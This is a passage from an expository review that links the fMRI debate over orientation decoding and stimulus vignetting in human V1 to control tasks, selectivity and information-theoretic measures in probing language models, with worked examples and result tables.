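Changing the stimulus can reveal a coarse source of orientation information, but showing that columns contribute requires a signal that varies at their scale. According to estimates that Roth and colleagues cite, orientation columns in human V1 are about 0.7 to 0.8 mm wide. Yacoub, Harel and Uğurbil reported in 2008 that they had imaged such columns with high-resolution fMRI at 7 tesla. Their work supports the idea that fMRI can detect columns under favourable conditions, but leaves largely open whether a decoder detects them with voxels of 2 or 3 mm.

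Olman more recently scanned participants with 0.6 mm voxels and did not find reliable preferences. In each of four scans, participants saw four 12-second blocks at each of eight orientations, so half of a session contained only 96 seconds of each orientation.

Several differences between experiments might explain the conflicting results. Roth and colleagues list the scanning method, nearby veins and the stimuli among the factors that could change the balance between fine and coarse signals. Head movement could also matter, because a shift that hardly affects a 3 mm voxel can move a 0.6 mm voxel onto a different column. Among 17 participants in Alink, Krugliak and colleagues' experiment, more head movement was strongly correlated with lower decoding accuracy (*r* = −0.7), although the effect was not limited to fine-scale patterns.

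### Remaining disagreements

Nobody in this dispute doubts that human V1 has orientation columns, and the researchers broadly agree that coarse patterns contribute to decoding. But Kriegeskorte's review called it controversial to claim that only coarse patterns contribute. The experiment with rings and wedges also changed how those patterns are interpreted. Freeman and colleagues had interpreted the radial map as a property of V1 neurons, but much of it may have come from their narrow ring. According to Roth and colleagues, vignetting in the 2018 experiment was roughly as strong as the radial bias in earlier studies.

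Researchers are still uncertain how much of the signal in a typical experiment comes from vignetting. Roth and Merriam earlier thought that vignetting was probably the only source, but by 2022 they had written with Kay that fMRI orientation signals probably combine coarse and fine components. The later position fits the evidence better because it is consistent with Wardle and colleagues' decoding throughout a large ring and does not require columns to contribute nothing.

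As de Lange and Ekman point out, the main conclusions of the two 2005 papers do not depend on whether the activity patterns were fine or coarse. A claim that a region has orientation-tuned neurons is much more vulnerable, because in most experiments changing the orientation of the stripes also changes how they interact with the window.

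## Control tasks and selectivity in neural network probing

The dispute over orientation decoding was mainly about the stimulus and the recording. Researchers were less suspicious of the decoders, since most were linear and had few trials to learn from. Probes for language models often have several layers and may train on hundreds of thousands of words, so researchers worry more that the probe computes the feature itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a baseline for measuring how easily a probe can do this.

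### A probe that learns the task

A probe trained to label each word's part of speech could use a distinction between nouns and verbs that the model already makes. It could also identify each word and learn from the labelled examples that "the" is a determiner and "dogs" a noun. In that case, the probe gets only the words' identities from the model and learns the grammar from its training labels. Testing on new sentences doesn't reveal this, because most of their words also appeared in the training sentences.

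The problem also applies to whole sentences. If a layer's activations still determine the sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task that is learnable from the sentence itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, compares this to a camera. One can train a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

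### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang's baseline is a second task that the model cannot have learned but the probe can. Let *V* be the vocabulary and *Y* the set of labels in the real task. For each word *v* in *V*, the researcher draws one label *C(v)* at random from *Y*. Every occurrence of *v* then has the label *C(v)*, whatever the sentence, in both the training and the test data. This is the control task. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on it, using the same activations, and calculates

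*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*.

Take a language with four words and three tags: noun (N), verb (V) and determiner (D). Suppose the random draw gives V to "dogs", D to "walk", D to "like" and N to "the".

| Sentence | Real tags | Control labels |
|---|---|---|
| dogs walk | N V | V D |
| dogs like the walk | N V D N | V D N D |

The real tag of "walk" depends on the sentence, but its control label does not. A probe that only recognises words and stores one label for each gets all six control labels right. It gets only five of the six real tags right, because it has to give "walk" the same tag both times. Its selectivity is therefore 83% − 100%, or −17 points. A second probe, which detects only whether the model treats a word as a noun, verb or determiner, gets all six real tags right. On the control task, it can get at most five labels right, by assigning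 V to nouns, D to verbs and N to determiners, so its selectivity is +17 points. In a real vocabulary of thousands of words, a word's part of speech would reveal almost nothing about its random label, so the second probe's selectivity would be much higher.

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew the random labels in proportion to the frequency of the real tags. Their other task was predicting dependency edges, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In "dogs like the walk", for example, "the" depends on "walk", and "walk" depends on "like". The answer is a position in the sentence, so a fixed label would not work for sentences of different lengths. They therefore randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

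A probe cannot learn the control label of a word that is missing from the training data. Its control accuracy is therefore at most the share of test words that also occur in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

### Experiments on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested their method on ELMo, a 2018 language model that is very small by current standards. ELMo computes a vector for each word from its letters, then passes the vectors through two layers that add information from the rest of the sentence. They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text in which linguists have marked the grammar and labeled each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

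They compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which have one or two hidden layers of nonlinear units between the activations and the output. The hidden layers had 1,000 units by default. For dependency edges, the simplest probe was bilinear, which scored each pair of words with a weighted sum of products of their activations. The table gives results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent.

| Task | Probe | Setting | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
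|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | Default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | Dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
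| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | Default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | Dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | Weight penalty | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

With the default settings, adding a hidden layer improved part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points and lowered selectivity by 21.5. For dependency edges, the probe with one hidden layer learned the random rules slightly better than the real grammar. Linear probes can also memorise a great deal, as the one tested here got 71.2% of the random part-of-speech labels right.

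Dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step, was the most popular way to limit probes' complexity. It considerably improved the bilinear probe's selectivity but did little for that of the multilayer probes, and sometimes lowered it. This makes sense because dropout is meant to prevent a classifier from learning patterns that fail on new data, whereas control labels still hold there, since the same words recur with the same labels.

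Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 was much better at raising selectivity for part of speech, and it barely reduced accuracy. Penalizing large weights raised selectivity for dependency edges but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for part of speech but clearly reduced accuracy for dependency edges.

Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of linear and multilayer part-of-speech probes. The multilayer probe often labelled words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, while the linear probe usually gave the correct singular tag. They suspected that the multilayer probe had separately detected a plural ending and a name, and combined them into a distinction that ELMo might not make.

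### Layers one and two

Earlier studies had found that probes tagged parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represented them better. The linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). The probe with one hidden layer showed the same pattern, with selectivities of 4.5 on the first layer and 8.8 on the second.

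The increase in selectivity came entirely from the control task. From the first layer to the second, the linear probe's accuracy fell by 6.0 points for the random labels and by 0.6 points for the real tags. Individual words had become harder to recognise, while parts of speech had become no easier to extract. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggested that the first layer's small lead in accuracy on the real tags might come from easier access to word identity.

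They described the second layer's advantage as consistent across probes and tasks, but their figures for dependency edges do not fully support this. The bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 points versus 6.2) and also more accurate there.

They wrote in the blog post that the reversal "merely reopens the question" and does not confirm the explanation about word identity. They presented selectivity as context for an accuracy figure, a measure of how well the probe could have done by memorising words. They did not claim that high selectivity proves that a model encodes a property, or that researchers should always choose the most selective probe. For dependency edges, they thought a multilayer probe might be better because a bilinear one seemed unable to extract some of the information.

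A control task tests only one alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy, that the probe memorised labels for individual inputs. It provides little evidence about whether the probe relies on other properties that accompany the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later survey of interpretability research, goes further and states that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

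### An objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the question behind control tasks was confused. They proposed that probing should measure the mutual information between a representation *R* and a label *T*:

*I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)*.

Here *H(T)* is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and *H(T|R)* is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Researchers cannot calculate *H(T|R)* directly, but apart from sampling error, a probe's average prediction loss (the cross-entropy, in bits) is never lower than it. Subtracting the loss from *H(T)* therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers have no reason to weaken a probe deliberately. Pimentel and colleagues called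 the choice between "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy.

They then drew an awkward conclusion from their own definition. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that processing data cannot add information about anything else. A network computes its activations from the sentence *S*, so

*I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S)*,

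where *R* now stands for the activations of the whole sentence. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, one could in principle work backwards from the activations to the sentence, and the two sides are equal. The network then contains exactly as much information about grammar as the text it has read. A perfect probe would reveal facts about the language and nothing about the network.

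Information can be present but hard to extract, like the information in retinal signals that distinguishes cats from dogs. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that a language model might make grammatical information easier to extract without adding any. They recommended that researchers study ease of extraction, but did not define it.

They also criticised the design of control tasks. A control task does not resemble natural language, because it gives every word a single label, while real words are often ambiguous. The ideal solution to a control task is a list of the training words with their labels and a default answer for all other words, which requires no learned weights. If 3% of the words in a test text are new and the default is wrong for 85% of them, this method is 97.45% accurate. Maximising selectivity also favours probes that are bad at memorising, although people who learn a language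 have to memorise its words.

The mistakes with plural names did not persuade them either. The multilayer probe was more accurate overall, so they expected the simpler probe to misrepresent the model more often.

They used a representation of each word on its own as the baseline, rather than random labels. They measured how much more a probe could learn about grammar from multilingual BERT, a 2018 model that reads words in context, than from fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. For English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a difference of 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages tested. It did better at labelling the type of each dependency in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

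Pimentel and colleagues estimated that the remaining uncertainty about part of speech in Finnish was 0.25 bits with BERT and 0.19 with fastText. In their theory, BERT cannot leave more uncertainty than fastText, because BERT's vectors should determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. They attributed such results to the difficulty of learning that relation from limited data. So although they had set out to measure the total information, their estimates also depended on how easily a probe could extract it.

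### Replies to the objection

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original dichotomy by splitting the loss into parts:

*loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL*.

The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse the probe's predictions are than the best possible ones from *R*. A low loss can therefore mean either that the representation is rich in information or that the probe has learned the task well.

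The equation is correct, but both explanations can be true at once. The shortfall is never negative, so a probe cannot achieve a low loss unless the information is in the representation. If the initial uncertainty is 3.6 bits and the loss on a large test set is 0.2 bits, the representation must carry at least about 3.4 bits, however the probe learned to use them. The equation matters more when researchers compare two layers, since one may have a lower loss only because its probe came closer to the ideal.

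Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that a baseline with random labels is equivalent to one with random representations. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by each baseline, and the correlations between the two rankings were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They concluded that the rankings "highly agree" because these correlations were similar to those between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same baseline, which were also very low. These results give little reason to treat the two baselines as interchangeable.

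A better reply is to drop the assumption that the probe has unlimited power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. They may contain full information about an opponent's plans, but someone who cannot break the code learns nothing from them. The paper therefore defines information relative to a family *𝒱* of predictors, such as all linear probes:

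*I_𝒱(R→T) = H_𝒱(T) − H_𝒱(T|R)*.

*H_𝒱(T|R)* is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve when it sees the representation, and *H_𝒱(T)* is the lowest it can achieve without it. This quantity is usable information. Decoding a message increases it, so the data-processing inequality no longer applies, and a network can make grammar more usable than it was in the text. (*Conditional probing* (2021) extends the idea to what a representation adds to a baseline.)

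Hewitt and Liang noted that a powerful enough probe could learn any task from a representation that preserves the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues later proved a version of this, which is a reason not to use total information as the goal of probing. Researchers can still ask what a limited probe can extract, but they then have to choose the limit.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, try to avoid choosing a limit by penalizing the probe's complexity. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a model's activations for a text, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

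If Alice and Bob both have the same trained probe, sending a label to which it gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. A label with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit. But Bob does not start with the trained probe, so Alice must also use bits to convey it. The total number of bits, called the description length, is small only if a probe can predict the labels well and can itself be described in few bits.

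Voita and Titov calculate it in two ways. The online code never sends the probe. With *K* possible labels, Alice sends the first 0.1% of them at a flat rate of log₂ *K* bits each. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe's predictions to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until the data run out. If Alice has sent *t₁*, *t₂*, … labels after each block, the total is

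*L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability given by the probe trained on the first *tᵢ* labels. A task that the probe can learn from few examples has a short code, because the predictions are good from early on.

The variational code sends the probe explicitly. It treats each weight as uncertain and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision. The probe's code length is the divergence between the trained distribution of weights and one that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. Training minimises the sum of this length and the code length of the labels, and removes units that add more bits to the probe than they save on the labels.

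Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 contains the word vectors before ELMo adds context. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
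| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1, the probe's accuracies for the real tags and the random labels were less than 6 points apart, but the code for the random labels was more than five times as long. The variational method cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random labels. The probe could memorise random labels, but only with much larger hidden layers.

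On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags, and the same happened in eight of the ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried. They regard accuracy as wrong in these cases, because the description length was always shorter for the real tags. But the accuracies are unsurprising, because the random labels depend only on the word, which a word vector identifies, whereas the real tags also depend on context, which the vector lacks. The description lengths also show that the probe had much more to learn to get the random labels right.

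Description length also gave steadier comparisons than accuracy. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed with the probe's random initialisation, while their description lengths remained clearly different.

The real tags had a shorter description length on layer 1 than on layer 2, which agrees with the ranking by accuracy. The difference between the control and real codes was larger on layer 2 (509 kilobits, compared with 385 on layer 1, for the variational code), which agrees with the ranking by selectivity. Description length therefore does not show which layer represents parts of speech better. Easier access to word identity could shorten the code for the real tags on layer 1, just as it could raise accuracy there.

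### Control tasks for large language models

Researchers still use Hewitt and Liang's method, sometimes with little change. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, gives each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied the method on a larger scale, to 25 models, from BERT to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in six languages. From each layer, their probes predicted a word's lexeme (its base word, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as plural or past tense).

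For English, linear probes identified the lexeme with 80% to 100% accuracy in early layers and less well in later ones. They identified the inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy in all layers. But selectivity was about 40 to 60 points for inflection and close to zero for lexemes, even where accuracy was highest. Li and Subramani took this to mean that surface correlations, rather than lexical structure, mostly explained the high lexeme accuracy in early layers. Linear probes were generally more selective than multilayer ones, as on ELMo, with some exceptions in Turkish.

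The result for lexemes may reflect the task more than the models. A word's form usually determines its lexeme, just as it determines its control label. Because there are so many lexemes, a probe has to learn the words almost one by one in either task, so selectivity could be near zero even if a model represented lexemes well. Inflection has only a few categories, each containing many words. A linear probe can use whatever a model's representations of past-tense forms have in common, but those of a random set of words have nothing comparable in common. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the much larger number of lexemes could explain part of the difference.

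A similar limit affects *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which extracts labels from a model through prompts. Its method scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Although the random labels are new to the model, the probe learns them from word identities that the model already represents, so control accuracy also depends on how clearly the representation preserves those identities.

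Some researchers design the test so that memorisation cannot help. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) trains probes to count how often a letter occurs in a word, and tests them only on words absent from training. The paper argues that it does not need a control task, because a memorised list of words and counts would be useless on the test. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tests probes on unseen pairs and triples of words, but still runs control tasks. A probe for the real task can generalise to these new combinations, but memorised labels do not help the control probe with them.

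Other papers keep the name or the purpose of a control task but not the feature that made it informative, random labels that a probe can learn in training and apply to new examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) completely shuffled the labels of a three-way task and found an average accuracy of 33.2% across 13 language models. Random labels with no link to the input cannot carry over to new examples, so a probe would score at chance however large its capacity. This shuffling is closer to the permutation test used for fMRI. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned a fixed random answer to each question in a test of vision-language models. If the probe never sees the test questions in training, it cannot learn their random answers either, so selectivity equals accuracy on the real task minus chance.

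Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the method more carefully. They saved the activations at each token of the reasoning that models wrote out before answering. They then copied these activations, one token at a time, into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, this produced the correct answer for an average of 17% of tokens. They then used a linear probe to predict from the activations whether copying them would produce the correct answer.

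Copying was more likely to work for tokens near the start of the reasoning. A probe could therefore do well by detecting a token's position and nothing else. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two control tasks around position instead of word identity:

- In the first, all tokens at the same position received one fixed random label. A probe could learn these labels only by detecting position.
- In the second, they shuffled the real labels among tokens at the same position in different questions. This kept the success rate at each position but removed any other link between activations and success.

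Each probe's score was the probability that it ranked a successful token above an unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across 25 reasoning tasks, the average score was 0.836 for the real labels, 0.615 for the first control and 0.552 for the second, giving selectivities of 0.221 and 0.284. Qwen 2.5 7B had similar selectivities of 0.197 and 0.263.

The second control is more useful here because it shows how well a probe can do from the actual success rates at each position. A score of 0.552 means that position explains little of the probe's performance, but it does not rule out other shortcuts. Some questions are easier for the model than others, and shuffling labels between questions also removes that difference, so a probe that had only learned to recognise easy questions could still beat the control.

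## Whether selectivity would detect the orientation confound

Mehrafarin and Konstas built their control labels around a specific confound, a token's position in the reasoning. Most control tasks base their labels only on the input's identity, but some researchers treat high selectivity as evidence against confounds in general. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025), for example, takes strong selectivity to show that models capture "information rather than surface correlations". But a control task probably would not have revealed that the window around the stripes supplied much of the orientation signal in V1, as two worked examples show.

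### A confound with high selectivity

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell whether a noun is the subject or the object of its verb. Suppose also that each noun in the dataset is a subject as often as an object, but 95% of subjects come before the verb and 95% of objects come after it, so word order is a confound.

Network A encodes whether a noun comes before or after the verb, but not its grammatical role. Network B encodes the role but not the word order, and a probe can decode the role with 90% accuracy. Both networks also carry some information about which noun it is.

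In the control task, each noun gets "subject" or "object" as a fixed random label. Suppose that for either network the probe memorises the labels of 30% of the nouns in the test sentences and guesses the other 70%. It then gets 30% + 35% = 65% right. Only the probe's ability to identify the nouns changes in the last two rows of the table.

| Network | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
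| A (word order) | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| B (grammatical role) | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| A, with no information about which noun it is | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| B, with 70% of nouns memorised | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

Network A has the higher selectivity although it does not encode grammatical role. The control task's random labels are unrelated to word order and role, so neither can help the probe predict them. When the networks have equal control scores, subtracting those scores does not change how the networks rank by accuracy on the real task. When the control scores differ, the difference reflects the probe's capacity and how easily it can tell the nouns apart, which do not explain why the probe succeeded on the real task.

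The exact figures don't matter much. Network A ranks higher as long as its control score is less than 5 points above network B's.

Control scores in real experiments also depend on such details. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* followed two small language models through training. Two of its tasks were predicting how far a word is from the word it depends on and how deep the word lies in the sentence's grammatical tree. Selectivity was negative for both tasks at every stage of training, because word identity was easier to read out than either property.

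In the tasks that tested probes on unseen word sequences, the control probe did worse than always predicting the average would have. On the paper's scale, perfect predictions score 1 and predicting the average scores 0, so the control score was negative. Subtracting it raised selectivity above the real score, and in some tasks above 1.

*Type and Complexity Signals* uses a variant of selectivity that shuffles the labels completely and divides the difference in accuracy by the control accuracy. It takes values above about 0.5 as a sign that a model exploits "genuine" linguistic patterns. With two equally common labels, the control accuracy would be about 50%, so network A would score (95 − 50)/50 = 0.90 and network B 0.80. Both scores are well above 0.5, and the network without the feature would score higher.

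### A control that includes the confound

Mehrafarin and Konstas' second control would rank the two networks correctly. In this example, it shuffles the real labels among nouns on the same side of the verb. After shuffling, 95% of the nouns before the verb still have the label "subject", so a probe on network A can again score 95% by using word order, and its selectivity is zero.

The probe on Network B does worse on the shuffled labels. The probability that a noun's shuffled label matches its true role is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. The probe recovers the true role 90% of the time, so its accuracy on the shuffled labels is 0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.095, or about 82%. Its selectivity is therefore about 8 points.

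This control works only if the researcher already suspects word order and some nouns break the usual pattern. If every subject came before its verb and every object after it, all nouns on the same side of the verb would have the same label, so shuffling would change nothing and selectivity would be zero for both networks.

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, similarly says that control tasks address probe capacity and memorisation, while other confounds need different controls. *Excess Separability* (2026) applies this distinction to a test of whether a language model has already seen a benchmark's questions. The test compares two sets of questions that may differ in wording or style, so the paper requires both a control with random labels and a comparison with the best classifier that uses only these surface differences.

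### Orientations in place of words

In the V1 experiments, the stripes always appeared in a fixed window, so the window's effect on the response accompanied orientation on every trial. Shuffling labels within each level of the confound would therefore be useless, as it is when every subject comes before its verb. An ordinary control task is still possible, with a fixed random label for each of the 16 orientations instead of for each word. *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* trained its decoder on seven runs and tested it on an eighth. Every run contained all 16 orientations, so the random labels would carry over from training to test, as they do for words.

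The simplest control task shuffles the orientation labels, using each once, so "vertical" might now mean stripes tilted 45°. The decoder still has to sort the same responses into the same 16 groups, so its accuracy does not change and selectivity is exactly zero. This is true both of a region with tuned neurons and of one that responds only to vignetting.

The argument relies on all orientations being equally common and on the decoder treating them as unrelated categories. Both conditions held for the 2018 decoder, which learned a separate average response for each orientation. The swapped names would be harder to learn for a decoder that predicted the angle as a number, because similar responses would no longer have similar labels.

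Hewitt and Liang draw each type's label independently, so two types can share a label. With 16 orientations and 16 equally likely labels, a draw uses about 10 different labels on average. Suppose the decoder identifies 54% of orientations correctly, the accuracy Freeman and colleagues reported, and then looks up the label of the orientation it picked. A wrong orientation has a 1 in 16 chance of having the same label as the right one, so the decoder would score 54% + 46%/16, or about 57%, on the control task. Selectivity would be 54% − 57%, or about −3 points, even if the region were full of neurons tuned to orientation.

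The problem resembles the one with Li and Subramani's lexemes. When every orientation is its own class, the probe only has to learn to recognise the types.

Grouping the orientations avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose the real task is to tell eight neighbouring orientations from the other eight, which is roughly whether the stripes lean left or right. The control task assigns eight orientations to each class at random. In the 2018 experiment, the responses to the 16 orientations formed a ring, with similar orientations next to each other. A linear boundary can separate one half of a ring from the other, but can rarely separate two groups scattered around it.

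A simple model of vignetting gives the size of this effect. Let voxel *i* have no tuned neurons, but let the window make its response rise and fall once as the stripes turn through 180°:

*r_i(θ) = a_i cos 2(θ − φ_i)*.

Here *θ* is the orientation of the stripes, *a_i* is the strength of the effect, and *φ_i* is the orientation that the voxel appears to prefer because of the window. The formula expands to

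*r_i(θ) = (a_i cos 2φ_i) cos 2θ + (a_i sin 2φ_i) sin 2θ*.

The expressions in brackets are fixed for each voxel, so cos 2*θ* and sin 2*θ* determine the response of the whole region. As *θ* changes, the point (cos 2*θ*, sin 2*θ*) moves around a circle. The 16 orientations are 16 evenly spaced points on that circle, and a linear decoder divides them with a straight line.

Without noise, a line can separate the neighbouring halves perfectly. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the 16 orientations for one class, and only 16 of them choose eight in a row. The best line for each choice classifies an average of about 12.1 of the 16 orientations correctly, or 76%. Average selectivity is therefore about 24 percentage points, although no neuron in the model is tuned to orientation. If the control labels alternate around the circle, the best line classifies only nine orientations correctly, and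 selectivity rises to 44 percentage points.

This result assumes a linear decoder and voxels that each have a single smooth peak. Noise would lower both accuracies, and a nonlinear decoder could learn the scattered classes and reduce selectivity to nearly zero. Voxels with several peaks, like those Pratte and colleagues reported, would add dimensions to the ring. If those dimensions were reliable enough, even a linear decoder could learn many of the scattered splits.

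Tuned neurons produce the same advantage for neighbouring orientations. In *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) analysed recordings of about 20,000 neurons in mouse V1. They compared an easier task, in which the correct answer seldom changed as the stripes turned, with a harder one, in which it changed often. The two classes of the easier task were well separated along the two main dimensions of the activity, while those of the harder task overlapped even along four. The easier task also had a lower error at every training-set size. Bordelon and Pehlevan reproduced this advantage in a simple model of V1 with tuned neurons.

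Positive selectivity in the two-class task therefore indicates only that the response changes gradually with orientation, as it would with either vignetting or real tuning.

### Memorised items in brain decoding

A control task can detect a decoder that memorises a label for each stimulus. This can happen in brain decoding when an experiment repeats a few pictures many times. Suppose people see the same four photographs of cats and four of dogs in every run. A decoder could learn the response to each photograph without using anything the cats have in common.

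Four photographs of cats and four of dogs can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, one of which separates the cats from the dogs. A researcher could train a decoder on each of the other 34 divisions as a control. If these decoders did as well as the one trained on cats and dogs, its accuracy would show only that the photographs produce different responses. If they did much worse, the responses to the cats would share something that the responses to the dogs lack. They could share it because the animals are cats or because most of the cats were photographed in dim light.

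Testing the decoder on new photographs, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend, also rules out memorisation but not reliance on the dim light. Likewise, a decoder trained on some left-leaning and right-leaning stripes and tested on other orientations would succeed on vignetting alone, because the new orientations fall between the old ones on the ring.

*Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own experiments. Probes could distinguish a language model's activity on knowledge tests from its activity on reasoning tests, but the two kinds of test also differed in subject, format and difficulty. Holding out whole tests did not remove those differences.

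### What carries over from brains to networks

Ivanova and colleagues argue that people who probe networks can learn from neuroscience's longer experience. They warn that in both fields, a powerful enough decoder can extract from an early stage of processing anything that can be decoded from a later one. Neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina". Citing Ritchie and colleagues, they add that artefacts in the data can often explain a decoder's success.

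They recommend choosing a probe to suit the purpose of the study, and they distinguish five purposes:

- finding out whether a feature is predictable from the activity at all
- comparing two sets of features as descriptions of the activity
- finding activity to alter in a causal experiment
- testing whether later stages could easily use a feature
- discovering how the system arranges its representations.

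The V1 dispute was largely about the second purpose, because researchers wanted to know whether orientation or the window's effect better described the responses. For such comparisons, Ivanova and colleagues prefer an encoder, a model that predicts activity from features rather than the reverse. Two features may be equally easy to decode even though one explains more of the activity. In network A, for example, grammatical role would explain nothing beyond what word order explains.

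Roth and colleagues used encoders in this sense when they compared two models of voxel responses to photographs. One model had far more parameters than the other, so Ivanova and colleagues' warning that a more complex set of features will probably fit better also applies to this comparison. But an encoder, like a decoder, cannot separate two features that always change together, such as the orientation of stripes in a fixed ring and the ring's effect on them.

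One difficulty in brain decoding is that voxels may sample orientation columns unevenly. This has no close counterpart in networks, because researchers can read every unit and see exactly which ones the probe weights. They may still not know what those units respond to, but they do not have to infer fine-scale activity from a blurred signal.

Many studies average a network's activations over all the tokens in a text, which brings back some of the blur found in fMRI. In a text of 20 tokens, a unit's average activation rises by 0.05 whether its activation rises by 1 at one token or by 0.05 at all 20. A probe trained on the average therefore cannot distinguish a strong local signal from a weak one spread over the text. Opposite changes in different tokens can also cancel out, much as the responses of differently tuned neurons can within a voxel. The researcher can usually go back and check the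 separate tokens, but a neuroscientist with a scan cannot do the same for separate neurons.

Unbalanced stimuli are as serious a problem for networks as for brains. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained probes on averaged activations from two language models with seven and nine billion parameters. One task was to classify restaurant reviews by whether the customer liked the service. Klein chose training reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time, then tested the probes on pairs of reviews that differed only in the opinion of the food.

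Many probes relied heavily on the opinion of the food. Klein compared probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one. In the smaller model, changing that opinion moved their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the average gap between scores for good and bad service. In the larger model, it moved them by 25% to 63% of that gap.

The two properties need not be linked in ordinary language. In a set of product reviews, words such as "I" and "my" appeared in 66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones. Klein then selected training reviews in which these words accompanied negative opinions 90% of the time. With this training data, adding or removing a first-person reference shifted the sentiment scores of equally accurate probes by 11% to 22% in the smaller model. Balancing the training data removed most of the systematic shift in three of the four tasks, though some remained for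 the restaurant reviews.

Selectivity would not have revealed the affected probes. If each review had a fixed random label and the test used only new reviews, every control probe would perform at chance, so ranking the probes by selectivity would give the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Klein found that accuracy was an unreliable guide to how much a probe depended on the unwanted property, with rank correlations ranging from −0.61 to +0.38 depending on the task and model.

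Klein's probes probably mixed two properties, both of which the models encoded, whereas a voxel affected only by vignetting has no orientation tuning. If a model encodes the service as well as the food, balanced training data can teach a probe to ignore the food. When the stripes always appear in the same ring-shaped window, no selection of trials can provide that balance, so the experimenter has to change the window.

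## Baselines built from the input and from untrained networks

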